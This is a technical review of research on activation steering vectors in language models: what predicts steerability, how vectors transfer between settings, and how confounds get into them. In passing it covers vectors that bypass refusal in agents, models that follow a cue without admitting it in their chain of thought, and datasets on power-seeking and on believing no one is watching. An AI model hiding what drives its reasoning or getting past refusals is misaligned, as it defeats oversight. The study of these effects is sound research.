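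Vectors for the behaviours that steered best approached their reference with fewer pairs because those behaviours had higher directional agreement.

### Agreement and separation

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean of all the differences. It is 1 if every pair differs in the same direction. With 250 pairs that differ in random directions, it would be about 0.06 rather than 0, because each difference contributes to the mean. Unlike the vector, agreement depends on how the positive and negative examples are paired.

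When pair differences disagree, they partly cancel, so their mean is shorter than a typical difference. If all the differences have the same length, the agreement equals the mean's length divided by that length. In Braun's most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the mean, which implies an agreement of about 0.5. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, which implies an agreement of less than 0.25. By the sampling formula, two vectors computed from independent samples need about 57 pairs each to reach a cosine of 0.95 if the agreement is 0.5, and about 285 each if it is 0.25.

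To measure separation, Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two class means and computed the discriminability index

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected positive and negative activations, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. A large d′ means that the two groups barely overlap along the steering direction.

Braun compared both measures with how steering changed the model's answers. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Braun subtracted the logit of the non-matching answer from that of the matching answer, averaged the difference over 500 new questions, and plotted the average against multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through these points. Braun also counted anti-steerable inputs, on which adding the vector lowered the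 logit difference.

The vector pushed the answer the wrong way on about a third of all inputs, and the share of these "anti-steerable" inputs ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Datasets with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs, and the rank correlations were statistically significant. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the model's representation of the behaviour poorly. The same pattern would appear if the model had one direction for the behaviour but the example questions expressed it inconsistently.

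Braun also measured separation along the directions found by logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. These directions separated the two classes with little or no overlap, even in the least steerable datasets. This is weak evidence about the model, because in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labelled. The discriminant-analysis d′ did not correlate significantly with the d′ along the mean difference. A behaviour can therefore be easy to classify even if its mean difference is a poor steering vector.

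### Seven prompt formats

If poor examples were the problem, better prompts should give better vectors. Braun compared seven prompt formats, each combining up to three ingredients: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples of it. When a format had no filled-in answer, Braun recorded the activation at the prompt's last token. Braun tested every vector on the same plain questions.

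Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Some of this difference probably comes from the token position, since choosing an answer letter and continuing after one require different computations. All seven formats still raised the average logit difference, and none was consistently best. Between 29% and 43% of inputs were anti-steerable, depending on the format. Behaviours that steered well with one format usually steered well with the others, and many of the correlations between formats were above 0.8. The correlations were much weaker for individual inputs, where results for the five-example format correlated negatively with those for several others.

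Braun infers that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour and only slightly on the prompt. The comparison is also close to an experiment on directional agreement, because adding instructions raised agreement sharply. Without a filled-in answer, 10 pairs were then enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. But these vectors steered no more reliably than the others, which suggests that agreement alone doesn't make steering work.

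A likely reason is that Braun wrote the instructions for each dataset as a whole, so the positive prompts shared much of their wording, as did the negative prompts. The difference between the two wordings adds almost the same vector to every pair, whether or not it has much to do with the behaviour. However, the comparison may have favoured vectors from the original filled-in format, because the test questions ended just before the answer letter, as in that format.

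### Signal-to-noise ratio across six models

Braun's results come from one model and one layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the idea on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 26 datasets about personality and attitudes, five about truth and seven about safety. For each dataset and layer, they built a vector from half the examples and measured its steerability on the other half, again as a slope.

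They compared four measures of the activations: signal-to-noise ratio, directional agreement, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. Manifold capacity describes how easily a flat boundary separates the two clouds of activations. To compute it, one projects the clouds onto random subspaces, finds the smallest number of dimensions in which they usually remain separable, and divides 2 by that number. Intrinsic dimension estimates in how many independent ways the pair differences vary.

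Across all models, datasets and layers, the correlation between signal-to-noise ratio and steerability was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. The table gives the correlations for each measure.

| Measure | Range over the six models | Controlling for layer | Controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
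| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The controls address two simpler explanations for the correlation. Some layers might have both a high ratio and strong steering for every behaviour, which would produce a correlation even if the ratio could not distinguish one behaviour from another. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore subtracted each layer's average from both quantities and correlated what remained. They did the same with each dataset's average, to test whether the ratio can identify the better layers for a given behaviour. The correlation remained under both controls, although the rank correlation was only 0.56 with the dataset control.

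Vector length may explain part of the correlation. Bhattarai and Alhanai steered with multiples of the raw mean difference, so a longer vector changes the activations more at the same multiplier. The signal-to-noise ratio also rises with vector length, so it would correlate with steerability to some degree even if every vector's direction were equally good. On the personality datasets, squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models. In the two Llama models, it correlated at only −0.03 and 0.12, while the full ratio still correlated at 0.70 and 0.65.

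Raw length is therefore not the whole explanation. But later layers rescale activations, so the strength of a vector's effect depends on its length relative to the activation's, and the ratio may partly measure this relative length. Comparing vectors of equal relative length would separate the effect of direction from the effect of length. This objection applies less to Braun's counts of anti-steerable inputs, because lengthening a vector usually strengthens its effect without reversing it.

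### A synthetic test with a known direction

Nobody knows the true direction for a behaviour in a real model, so Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations with a known target direction. Each activation was a sum of the target direction and between 20 and 120 background directions, chosen from a dictionary with up to 100 times as many directions as dimensions. The target's average strength was 0.2 to 1.8 higher in the positive class, while the background strengths came from the same distribution in both classes. Across 6,000 runs with 400 pairs each, they varied the number of dimensions, the size of the dictionary, the largest overlap between directions, the number of active background directions and the gap between the classes.

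Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with recovery, the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction. Its correlation with the number of active features was −0.33, and its correlation with the largest overlap was −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Within groups of runs that had the same dimensions, dictionary size, overlap and number of active features, the median correlation with recovery was 0.92. They take this as evidence that the ratio predicts steering because it indicates how closely the vector matches the true direction.

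Simple averaging predicts all three results. No background feature shifts between the classes, so only sampling noise can move the mean difference away from the target. With n pairs, the measured ratio Ŝ and the recovery cosine are related by approximately

cosine² ≈ 1 − 1/(nŜ)

Since n was always 400, a higher ratio almost guarantees better recovery. The number of active features correlates less strongly with recovery. More active features add variance, which lowers the ratio, but the gap between the classes also varied and had a large effect. With 20 active features, for example, the sampling formula gives a recovery cosine of roughly 0.18 at the smallest gap and 0.85 at the largest. Overlap doesn't change the expected mean difference, and it doesn't change the total variance much.

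The experiment contains no confounds, so it cannot show that a high ratio in a real model indicates the right direction. Suppose a background feature perpendicular to the target also shifted between the classes by as much as the target does. The squared length of the mean difference would double, and the signal-to-noise ratio would roughly double with it, but the cosine with the true direction could not exceed 0.71.

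The experiment also involves no steering, so it cannot detect interference in later layers. The overlap result shows only that overlap does not spoil the estimate of the direction.

### Can the model's output read the concept?

Agreement and signal-to-noise ratio describe the examples, but not what the model does with the activations afterwards. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) instead uses linear accessibility, a measure based on the model's own output step. A model normally converts only its final activation into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activation at an earlier layer. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the correct token then scores highest, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of". Measuring it requires no training.

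Billa tested 24 concepts with two answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia", using about 22 items per answer and fixed sentence templates. The steering vector was the mean activation for one answer minus the mean for the other, and Billa measured success by how much the vector raised the target answer's probability. Across five models, the rank correlation between a concept's highest accessibility at any layer and its largest rise in probability was 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, the continent concept reached an accessibility of 0.41, and its vector raised the target's probability by 0.198. For the concept with the answers "ancient" and "modern", both figures were zero.

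Concepts like the last one inflate the correlation, because any measure that separates hopeless cases from the rest will correlate highly. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. The result also depends on the uniform design, since the correlation was 0.18 and not significant across five more varied tasks, including arithmetic and geography.

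Billa's results confirm that classifying a concept accurately is not enough to steer it. Logistic regression probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa predicts that if even a small neural network cannot recover the answer from a layer's activations, no steering method will work at that layer. If the network can recover the answer but the model's output step cannot, a mean difference should fail, although more complex methods might succeed. If the output step can also recover it, a mean difference should work. However, the small network may work out the answer from the words in the prompt, so its success does not prove that the model already represents the answer.

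Accessibility predicts steering partly because of the arithmetic of the output step. Near the end of the model, adding a vector that this step converts into a high score for "Asia" will make "Asia" more probable, whatever else the vector does. Accessibility is therefore a practical test for one-token answers, but weak evidence that the model uses the direction to represent continents. It may be less suitable for broader behaviours. On Billa's tasks, accessibility stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers, whereas Panickssery and colleagues steered behaviours such as corrigibility best at around layer 13 of 32.

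### Sensitivity and types of failure

Billa also measures perturbation sensitivity by nudging an activation in ten random directions, by 1% of its length, and dividing the resulting change in the output logits by the size of the nudge. In Gemma-2-2B, steering worked worse at layers with higher sensitivity, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.99 on the five varied tasks. Billa interprets this as a sign that the representation is unstable at those layers, so steering has unpredictable effects. Depth could also explain the correlations, because activations grow longer in later layers and a nudge of a given size then has less effect. Billa controlled for depth only when testing accessibility, which still had a correlation of 0.51 with steering.

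To see why individual prompts failed, Billa clustered them by these and similar measurements on three of the tasks. Each share is a range across those tasks.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative projection on the steering vector |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | The measurements look normal, and the correct token ranks second to fifth |
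| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | Sensitivity is high, and the activation is far from the average |
| Low engagement | about 10% | Sensitivity and projection are both very low |

Billa attributes the first type to missing knowledge, arguing that the model does not represent the concept for that prompt. The same pattern could arise if the model represents the concept in a direction the vector does not capture, and the clustering cannot separate these two cases.

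Steering also clearly failed for at least one concept with moderate accessibility. The concept of odd and even numbers had an accessibility of 0.27, but steering barely changed the answers. When Billa passed the vector itself through the output step, "odd" ranked below 13,000th in the vocabulary. Checking the target token's rank is therefore a useful addition, and it also requires no steering.

### Do the predictions hold for open-ended text?

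Braun, like Bhattarai and Alhanai, scored two answer tokens at a single position. A vector can change which token the model prefers there without changing what it writes at length. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B's free-text answers towards 50 targets, including personality traits, public figures and punctuation habits. GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly each answer showed the target. The separation between positive and negative examples did not predict these ratings (correlation −0.045, p = 0.76).

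Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the variation within each class, so their finding does not refute the results for signal-to-noise ratio. They also describe the separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's tests on the same model, squared length also had almost no linear correlation with steerability when it was not divided by that variation. The full ratio has not yet been tested against open-ended text.

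Bas and Novak also found that the raw separation shrank as they added examples, while steering improved. The separation shrank because sampling noise lengthens the estimated mean difference when there are few examples. A large separation in a small sample may therefore be mostly noise.

A slope measured over a few small multipliers also does not show how strongly one can steer before the text deteriorates. In Bas and Novak's free-text results, expression of the target rose and then fell as steering strength increased, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. Relevance averaged 44 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 80 when they described the target in the prompt instead.

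### Prediction is not explanation

Braun acknowledges, as do Bhattarai and Alhanai, that their correlations do not establish a cause. A third factor, such as a coherent linear representation inside the model, could produce both well-aligned examples and successful steering. Braun considers a decisive experiment infeasible for now, because nobody can identify or control the true representation of a behaviour.

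In a more modest experiment, a researcher could choose one set of pairs with high agreement and another with low agreement for the same behaviour, build a vector of equal length from each at the same token position, and compare how well they steer. This would avoid the changes in wording and position that complicate the comparison of prompt formats.

Even if high directional agreement did improve steering, the vector could still represent a confound. If the flattering answers in a dataset were also consistently more polite, politeness would raise both the agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio. Test questions from the same dataset would not reveal this, because their flattering answers would be more polite too, so a vector that mostly added politeness would still appear to steer towards flattery.

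## Does a vector taken from one set of inputs work on others?

A steering vector often works on inputs unlike those it was computed from, but its effect on them can shrink, vanish or reverse. A failure on new inputs has at least three possible explanations, and the usual measurements don't distinguish between them.

### Forty datasets and two models

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure the problem at scale. They used 40 datasets of two-option questions. Most came from a collection in which a language model had written 1,000 questions for each behaviour, including political and religious views, personality traits and risky tendencies such as power-seeking. For each dataset, they built a Contrastive Activation Addition vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested the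 vector on the remaining 50%. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21.

They also introduced the measure of steerability that Braun later used, which is the slope of the average logit difference against the multiplier. If steerability is 2, raising the multiplier by 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about seven.

Earlier studies had mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues also computed the slope for each question separately, and it varied widely within every dataset. The slopes clustered around one positive value for questions about accepting a new, neutral goal, but formed two clusters for questions about short-sightedness. In some datasets, one cluster was negative, so the vector made the matching answer less likely. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable in this way, even though the test questions came from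 the same source as the training questions.

Some behaviours barely responded to steering. Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the least steerable datasets and found almost the same best layer, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the weak response. They suggest that the examples may have been too few or of poor quality, that the model may not represent these behaviours linearly, or that one label may cover several behaviours.

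Increasing the steering strength does not solve the problem. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering at ordinary strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. A multiplier of 8 had an effect on nearly all of them, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic.

### The answer letter

In datasets with many anti-steerable inputs, Tan and colleagues found that a question's steerability often depended on which letter stood for the matching answer. They had balanced the data so that "A" and "B" were the matching answer equally often, as were "Yes" and "No" where those were the options. Even so, the vector for accepting a neutral goal worked better when the matching answer was "B", and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was "A". Many vectors also worked better when the matching answer was "Yes". These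 format details explained much of the variation in steerability in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

A made-up example shows how a vector can work on average and still fail on half of the inputs. Suppose one unit of the vector raises the matching answer's logit by 0.5 relative to the other answer, and also raises "A" by 0.8 relative to "B" on every question. Steerability is then 1.3 when "A" matches and −0.3 when "B" matches. If each letter matches on half of the inputs, the average is 0.5, but the inputs where "B" matches are anti-steerable and the slopes form two clusters.

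If the letters are balanced, subtracting the means should cancel the difference between them, but later layers may still turn the vector into a preference for "A", for example because the behaviour's direction overlaps with the letter's. Correcting the model's ordinary preference for one letter doesn't remove this bias, which lies in how much steering changes the logits. Reporting steerability separately for each letter would at least reveal the bias.

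### Changed prompts

Tan and colleagues tested transfer by adding a sentence to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For the belief that nobody is watching, the encouraging version was "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They put the sentence either in the system message, which holds the model's general instructions, or at the start of the user's message. In two tests, they took a vector from the plain prompt and applied it when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In two others, they took a vector from prompts whose system message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user's message did the opposite.

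Datasets that steered well on the original prompts usually steered well on the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation only compares the order of the datasets, however, and average steerability fell on the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

To compare a transferred vector with a locally made one, Tan and colleagues defined relative steerability:

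s_rel = s(v_A, D_B) / s(v_B, D_B)

Here v_A and v_B are the vectors from prompt settings A and B, and s(v, D_B) is the steerability of vector v on the questions in setting B. A ratio of 1 means the vector from A works as well in B as B's own vector. The vectors are scaled to equal length, so the ratio compares only their directions.

Relative steerability tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently in the two settings, though the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). The difference in behaviour correlated more strongly with the cosine similarity of the two vectors (−0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen). This is inconvenient in practice because people usually steer a model to make it do something it does not already do.

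Transfer also matters for the linear representation hypothesis. Tan and colleagues point out that success on familiar inputs is evidence only of local linearity, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. The hypothesis requires the same direction to work across distant regions too.

### Does success depend on the dataset or the model?

Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The two models' steerabilities had a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. Squaring these figures suggests that one model's ranking accounts for about 59% of the variance in the other's on the original prompts, and about a third on the changed ones. The rest includes measurement noise as well as real differences between the models. The correlations for the variance of steerability within each dataset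 were 0.47 and 0.49, so the models share less than a quarter of the variation in how reliable steering is.

Each dataset here combines a behaviour with one way of writing questions about it, so the comparison can't show whether a behaviour steers poorly because of how models represent it or because its questions are poor. Braun's finding that directional agreement between pairs predicts steerability is ambiguous for the same reason.

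Models can also rank behaviours similarly while differing in how strongly steering affects them. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences. They did not test difference-in-means vectors, however. They tested three other methods:

- **Function vectors** add up the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples of a task. Adding the sum to the activations on a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task.
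- **Task vectors** are activations from a prompt with worked examples. They replace the activation on a new prompt.
- **DoLa** adds no vector. It compares the next-token probabilities at the final layer with those at an earlier layer, and uses the change to favour factual answers.

Da Silva and colleagues tested function and task vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation. They compared the model's accuracy after steering with its accuracy when given five worked examples. The table gives the share of model and task combinations in which steering recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

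| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 90% recovered | Fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The best layer varied widely, and some models did not respond at any layer. DoLa raised one accuracy score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.26 to 0.32 in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.39 in Qwen 2 72B. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no clear pattern explaining the differences. These results are a reason not to generalise from one or two models, though they don't show how often difference-in-means vectors fail.

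### Writing tasks and agents

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested whether vectors carry over to ordinary writing, which multiple-choice tests cannot show. They built difference-in-means vectors for 36 writing traits in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, written under instructions to show or avoid the trait. They tuned the layer and strength on these questions, then applied the vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails.

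In both models, the vectors for second-person narration and for headers worked much less well on the new tasks than on the original one, while the vector for a tweet-like style worked better. Summaries lost more traits than emails did. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the vectors may capture aspects of a trait that are specific to the original task. But GPT-4.1-mini rated the original answers from 0 to 100, whereas GPT-4o rated the new texts from −2 to 2, so part of the difference in results may come from the change of judge and scale.

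A vector may also appear to fail because the new setting needs a different strength. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, applied refusal vectors in single chat replies and in agents, which work through a task over several turns using tools. Pinto tried a range of strengths in each setting and estimated the strength that produced half the full steering effect. For the vector that bypassed refusal in Qwen2.5 7B, that strength was 17.0 in chat and 6.2 in the agent. For the vector that induced refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, it was 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent.

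Comparing effects at a single steering strength can therefore be misleading. In one case, the effect in the agent was ten times the effect in chat at one strength, but only 0.84 times at another. Two of Pinto's eight comparisons failed the validity checks, including one where the agent's text became incoherent at high strengths. Even so, a researcher should try several strengths before concluding that a vector does not transfer.

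### Successful transfer can also mislead

Some vectors work well on other sets of inputs. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors built only from mathematics problems changed how confident three models said they were when answering questions about general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that vectors for particular languages transfer between most of the tasks tested.

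The confidence result makes it unlikely that mathematical notation explains the effect. But a vector that made the model write higher percentages in general would produce the same result. Asking the model for percentages unrelated to its confidence would test for this.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering* gives a stronger reason for caution. For six of seven datasets, the vector that most often moved answers in the right direction came from a different dataset. For questions about whether the model is aware of being an AI, the best vector was one for accepting more helpful goals. It worked on 72.6% of prompts, although its cosine similarity with the dataset's own vector was −0.42. Picking the best of several vectors favours lucky ones, so the best may be only slightly better than the others. Still, a vector that works on new questions may be changing something about how the model answers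 rather than the concept it is named after.

### Steering for faithful reasoning

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether vectors that steer a model's written reasoning work on inputs other than those they were taken from. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer. The cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, hidden metadata, a hint about the grading or an improperly obtained tip. They counted reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the cue, because a model that follows the cue without mentioning it gives a misleading account of its reasoning.

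Their main vector was the average activation over responses that mentioned the cue minus the average over responses that did not. They tested every combination of training cue and test cue on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With the Stanford cue, they tested every combination of training dataset and test dataset from GPQA, MMLU and BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest model. With the Stanford cue, the share of responses mentioning it rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. The share hardly changed in Gemma-3 4B, or in Qwen-3.5 9B on MMLU and BBH. It rose by 5 points in Qwen-3.5 9B on GPQA, but with 136 test questions, that increase could be due to chance.

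When Nguyen and colleagues moved a vector to another setting, its effect depended mostly on the new setting rather than the original one. The table gives the correlation between a transferred vector's effect and the effect of steering when training and testing used the same setting.

| | Transfer between cues | Transfer between datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with steering in the test setting | 0.87 | 0.97 |
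| Correlation with steering in the training setting | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The correlations in the first row are somewhat inflated because both measurements used the same test questions and the same unsteered responses. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for datasets. Some of that fall is due to the smaller samples. After correcting for the noise in these samples, they found both results compatible with a perfect correlation, though the estimate for cues remains imprecise.

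In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from all three datasets appeared to help on GPQA, including those that had no effect on their own datasets. Nguyen and colleagues infer that a vector can capture something useful even if it has no effect on the dataset it came from. However, all three tests used the same unsteered responses for comparison, so if those responses scored low by chance, all three vectors would look helpful.

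A higher rate of mentions also meant different things on different datasets. In Gemma-3 12B, the share of cue-following responses that did not mention the cue fell from 31% to 5% on MMLU, but only from 39% to 37% on GPQA. Most of the increase in mentions on GPQA came from responses that mentioned the cue without following it.

### Similar directions without similar effects

The directions of these vectors did not predict where they would work. The table gives the cosine similarities between vectors for the Stanford cue.

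| Datasets compared | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| BBH and GPQA | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| BBH and MMLU | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| GPQA and MMLU | 0.42 | 0.78 |

The Qwen vectors were moderately aligned, far more than random directions would be, but had little or no reliable effect. In Gemma-3 12B, the BBH vector increased mentions of the cue on MMLU even though it was nearly perpendicular to the MMLU vector.

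Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient descent to find vectors that were nearly perpendicular to the mean differences but had similar effects. They do not list an experiment with random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how specific the effects were to any of these directions. They also chose a separate layer for each dataset, using a probe that they describe as a weak guide. In Gemma-3 12B, the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10. Some of the differences between datasets may therefore be due to the choice of layer.

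### Three explanations for failed transfer

Suppose a vector steers a model in context A, but no strength that keeps the text coherent makes it work in context B. The model may represent the behaviour along different directions in the two contexts. Or it may use the same direction in both, but the later layers do not respond to it in B. A third possibility is that the vector contains a confound that accompanies the behaviour in A but not in B.

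The table shows what the simplest form of each explanation predicts. The last column covers a test on new examples from A with the suspected confound reversed, such as flattering answers that are less polite than the alternatives.

| Explanation | Does a vector built in B steer B? | Are the vectors from A and B similar? | What happens when the confound is reversed in A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction differs | Yes | No | The vector still moves the behaviour as intended |
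| Later layers in B do not use the shared direction | No | Yes | The vector still moves the behaviour as intended |
| The vector from A contains a confound | Yes, if the examples from B are clean | Less than the shared behaviour would predict | The vector follows the confound |

B's own vector can outperform the transferred one either because B uses a different direction or because of a confound, so relative steerability does not distinguish the two. Low cosine similarity can also result from either, or from too few examples. The researcher should first compare two vectors from separate samples of the same context, to see how much sampling noise alone lowers the similarity. Reversing the confound then shows whether the confound or a different direction is responsible.

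To show that a shared direction has no effect on later layers in B, the researcher also has to show that the direction is present in B. The vector from A should separate positive from negative examples there, even though adding it does nothing. A vector that separates the examples can still have the opposite of the intended effect when added. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions on which positive examples score higher, but which reduce the behaviour when added, and reduce it more at higher strengths. In such cases, the direction does affect later layers, but in the opposite way from what the examples suggest.

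The Qwen-3.5 9B result looks like a shared direction that later layers do not use, but it is not strictly a failure of transfer, because most of the vectors had no effect even on their own datasets. Nguyen and colleagues also took the positive and negative examples from the model's own responses instead of using matched pairs, so the responses that mention a cue may be longer or concern different kinds of questions. Either difference could make the vectors similar. A better test would match the responses for length and subject, build all the vectors at one layer, and check whether each vector separates the responses on the other datasets before steering with it.

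In Tan and colleagues' tests with changed prompts, the vectors grew less similar as the model's behaviour changed. This could mean that the prompts produced different directions for the same behaviour, but the sentences added to the prompts are also a possible confound. An answer that shows the behaviour follows the instruction when the prompt encourages that behaviour, and defies it when the prompt discourages it. The vector may therefore include "follow the instruction" in the first case and its opposite in the second. This would make the vectors less similar even if the direction for the behaviour never changed. It could also lower relative steerability, because a vector made under the test prompt would benefit from the instruction in a way that a transferred vector would not.

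A researcher could check this by averaging the vectors from the encouraging and discouraging prompts, which should largely cancel the contribution from following instructions. If the averaged vector transferred better than either of the two alone, the confound would be the more likely explanation. If it transferred no better, and the vectors still differed by more than sampling noise would explain, the case for different directions would be stronger.

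## What else gets into the vector, and can it be removed?

A steering vector can contain a confound even when researchers match the example texts carefully. They often sort examples by what the model did, such as whether it answered correctly, and anything that correlates with that behaviour also ends up in the vector. Balancing the examples can cancel such a confound. Filtering the activations with a sparse autoencoder mostly removes small irrelevant differences and can leave a large confound in place.

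### A vector that contains the answer

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the first entails or contradicts the second. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails that Bob is a friend of Alice, while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts the claim that Alice is married to Alice. The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so on 16,384 problems it got 99.7% of the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

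To repair this, Yuan and Vlachos built a difference-in-means vector at layer 13 of 16. According to their appendix, they subtracted the average activation over 100 contradictions that the model had labelled wrongly from the average over 100 that it had labelled correctly, with the help of worked examples in the prompt. Both groups contained the same kind of problem, so the content should roughly cancel. But every correct answer was "contradiction" and every wrong one was "entailment", so the vector includes the difference between the two labels, along with anything that separates good reasoning from bad.

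As a repair, Yuan and Vlachos added the vector only on contradictions. The model then got all of them right, and its other answers did not change. However, a model that always said "contradiction" on those problems would have had the same score.

### Testing the vector where the model already succeeds

Yuan and Vlachos propose a check called cross-rule transfer. The researcher finds related problems with the same possible answers on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate, and adds the vector on all of them. Accuracy should stay high if the vector improves reasoning, but if it adds a preference for one label, the model should start giving that label on problems where that label is wrong.

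On 500 entailment problems, the vector lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model labelled 298 of them contradictions, compared with 2 before steering.

Several other results support the same explanation:

- Adding the vector only at the final label repaired every contradiction, while adding it only during the written reasoning repaired none.
- Simply raising the score of the label "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks, although Yuan and Vlachos used only 100 questions from each.
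- A vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, lowered accuracy on the entailment problems to 44.2%. The confound therefore does not depend on taking a difference in means.
- A vector built from errors on MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, lowered accuracy to 35.4% on MNLI problems that the model had previously handled well.

One control is harder to interpret. Yuan and Vlachos randomly reassigned the examples to the two groups and built another vector, which also made the model answer "contradiction" every time. Two random groups should have almost the same average activation. But Yuan and Vlachos scale every vector to the same length, so if the labels were slightly imbalanced by chance, the result could be a full-strength label vector. This is a reason to report the length of a mean difference before rescaling it.

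The paper is also inconsistent about steering strength. According to the text, no strength repairs the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but a table lists perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, all below the 1.5 used in the main test. If the table is right, a lower strength may avoid the damage.

Even perfect accuracy would not show that the vector had improved the model's reasoning. The unsteered model might already give "contradiction" a higher score on contradictions than on entailments, but never high enough to choose it. Adding the same constant to that score on every problem could then make all the model's answers correct.

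Cross-rule transfer also can't rule out that a vector contains something useful, because a strong preference for one label could hide a smaller improvement in reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos recommend measuring the cosine similarity between the vector and the label direction in the model's output weights, but did not measure it themselves.

### Correct and incorrect medical answers

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found a related problem in longer reasoning. Liu had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times, and sorted the wrong answers into three types: missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and "overthinking". A wrong answer counted as overthinking if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. For each type, Liu subtracted the average activation over those failures from the average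 over correct answers.

The three vectors were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.82. Liu reports that 88% of each vector lay along a shared direction from incorrect to correct answers. The 88% appears to be a share of squared length, since three vectors with that average cosine have about 88% of their squared length along their mean. In Qwen2.5 7B, the shared part averaged only 59%, but was 85% for the overthinking vector.

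Some overlap is expected because all three vectors use correct answers as the positive side. To check for this, Liu subtracted the average for missing knowledge from the average for overthinking, leaving out correct answers. The result still had a cosine of 0.86 with the direction from incorrect to correct answers. That direction may partly reflect how easy a question is for the model, since overthinking failures by definition occur on questions it usually gets right.

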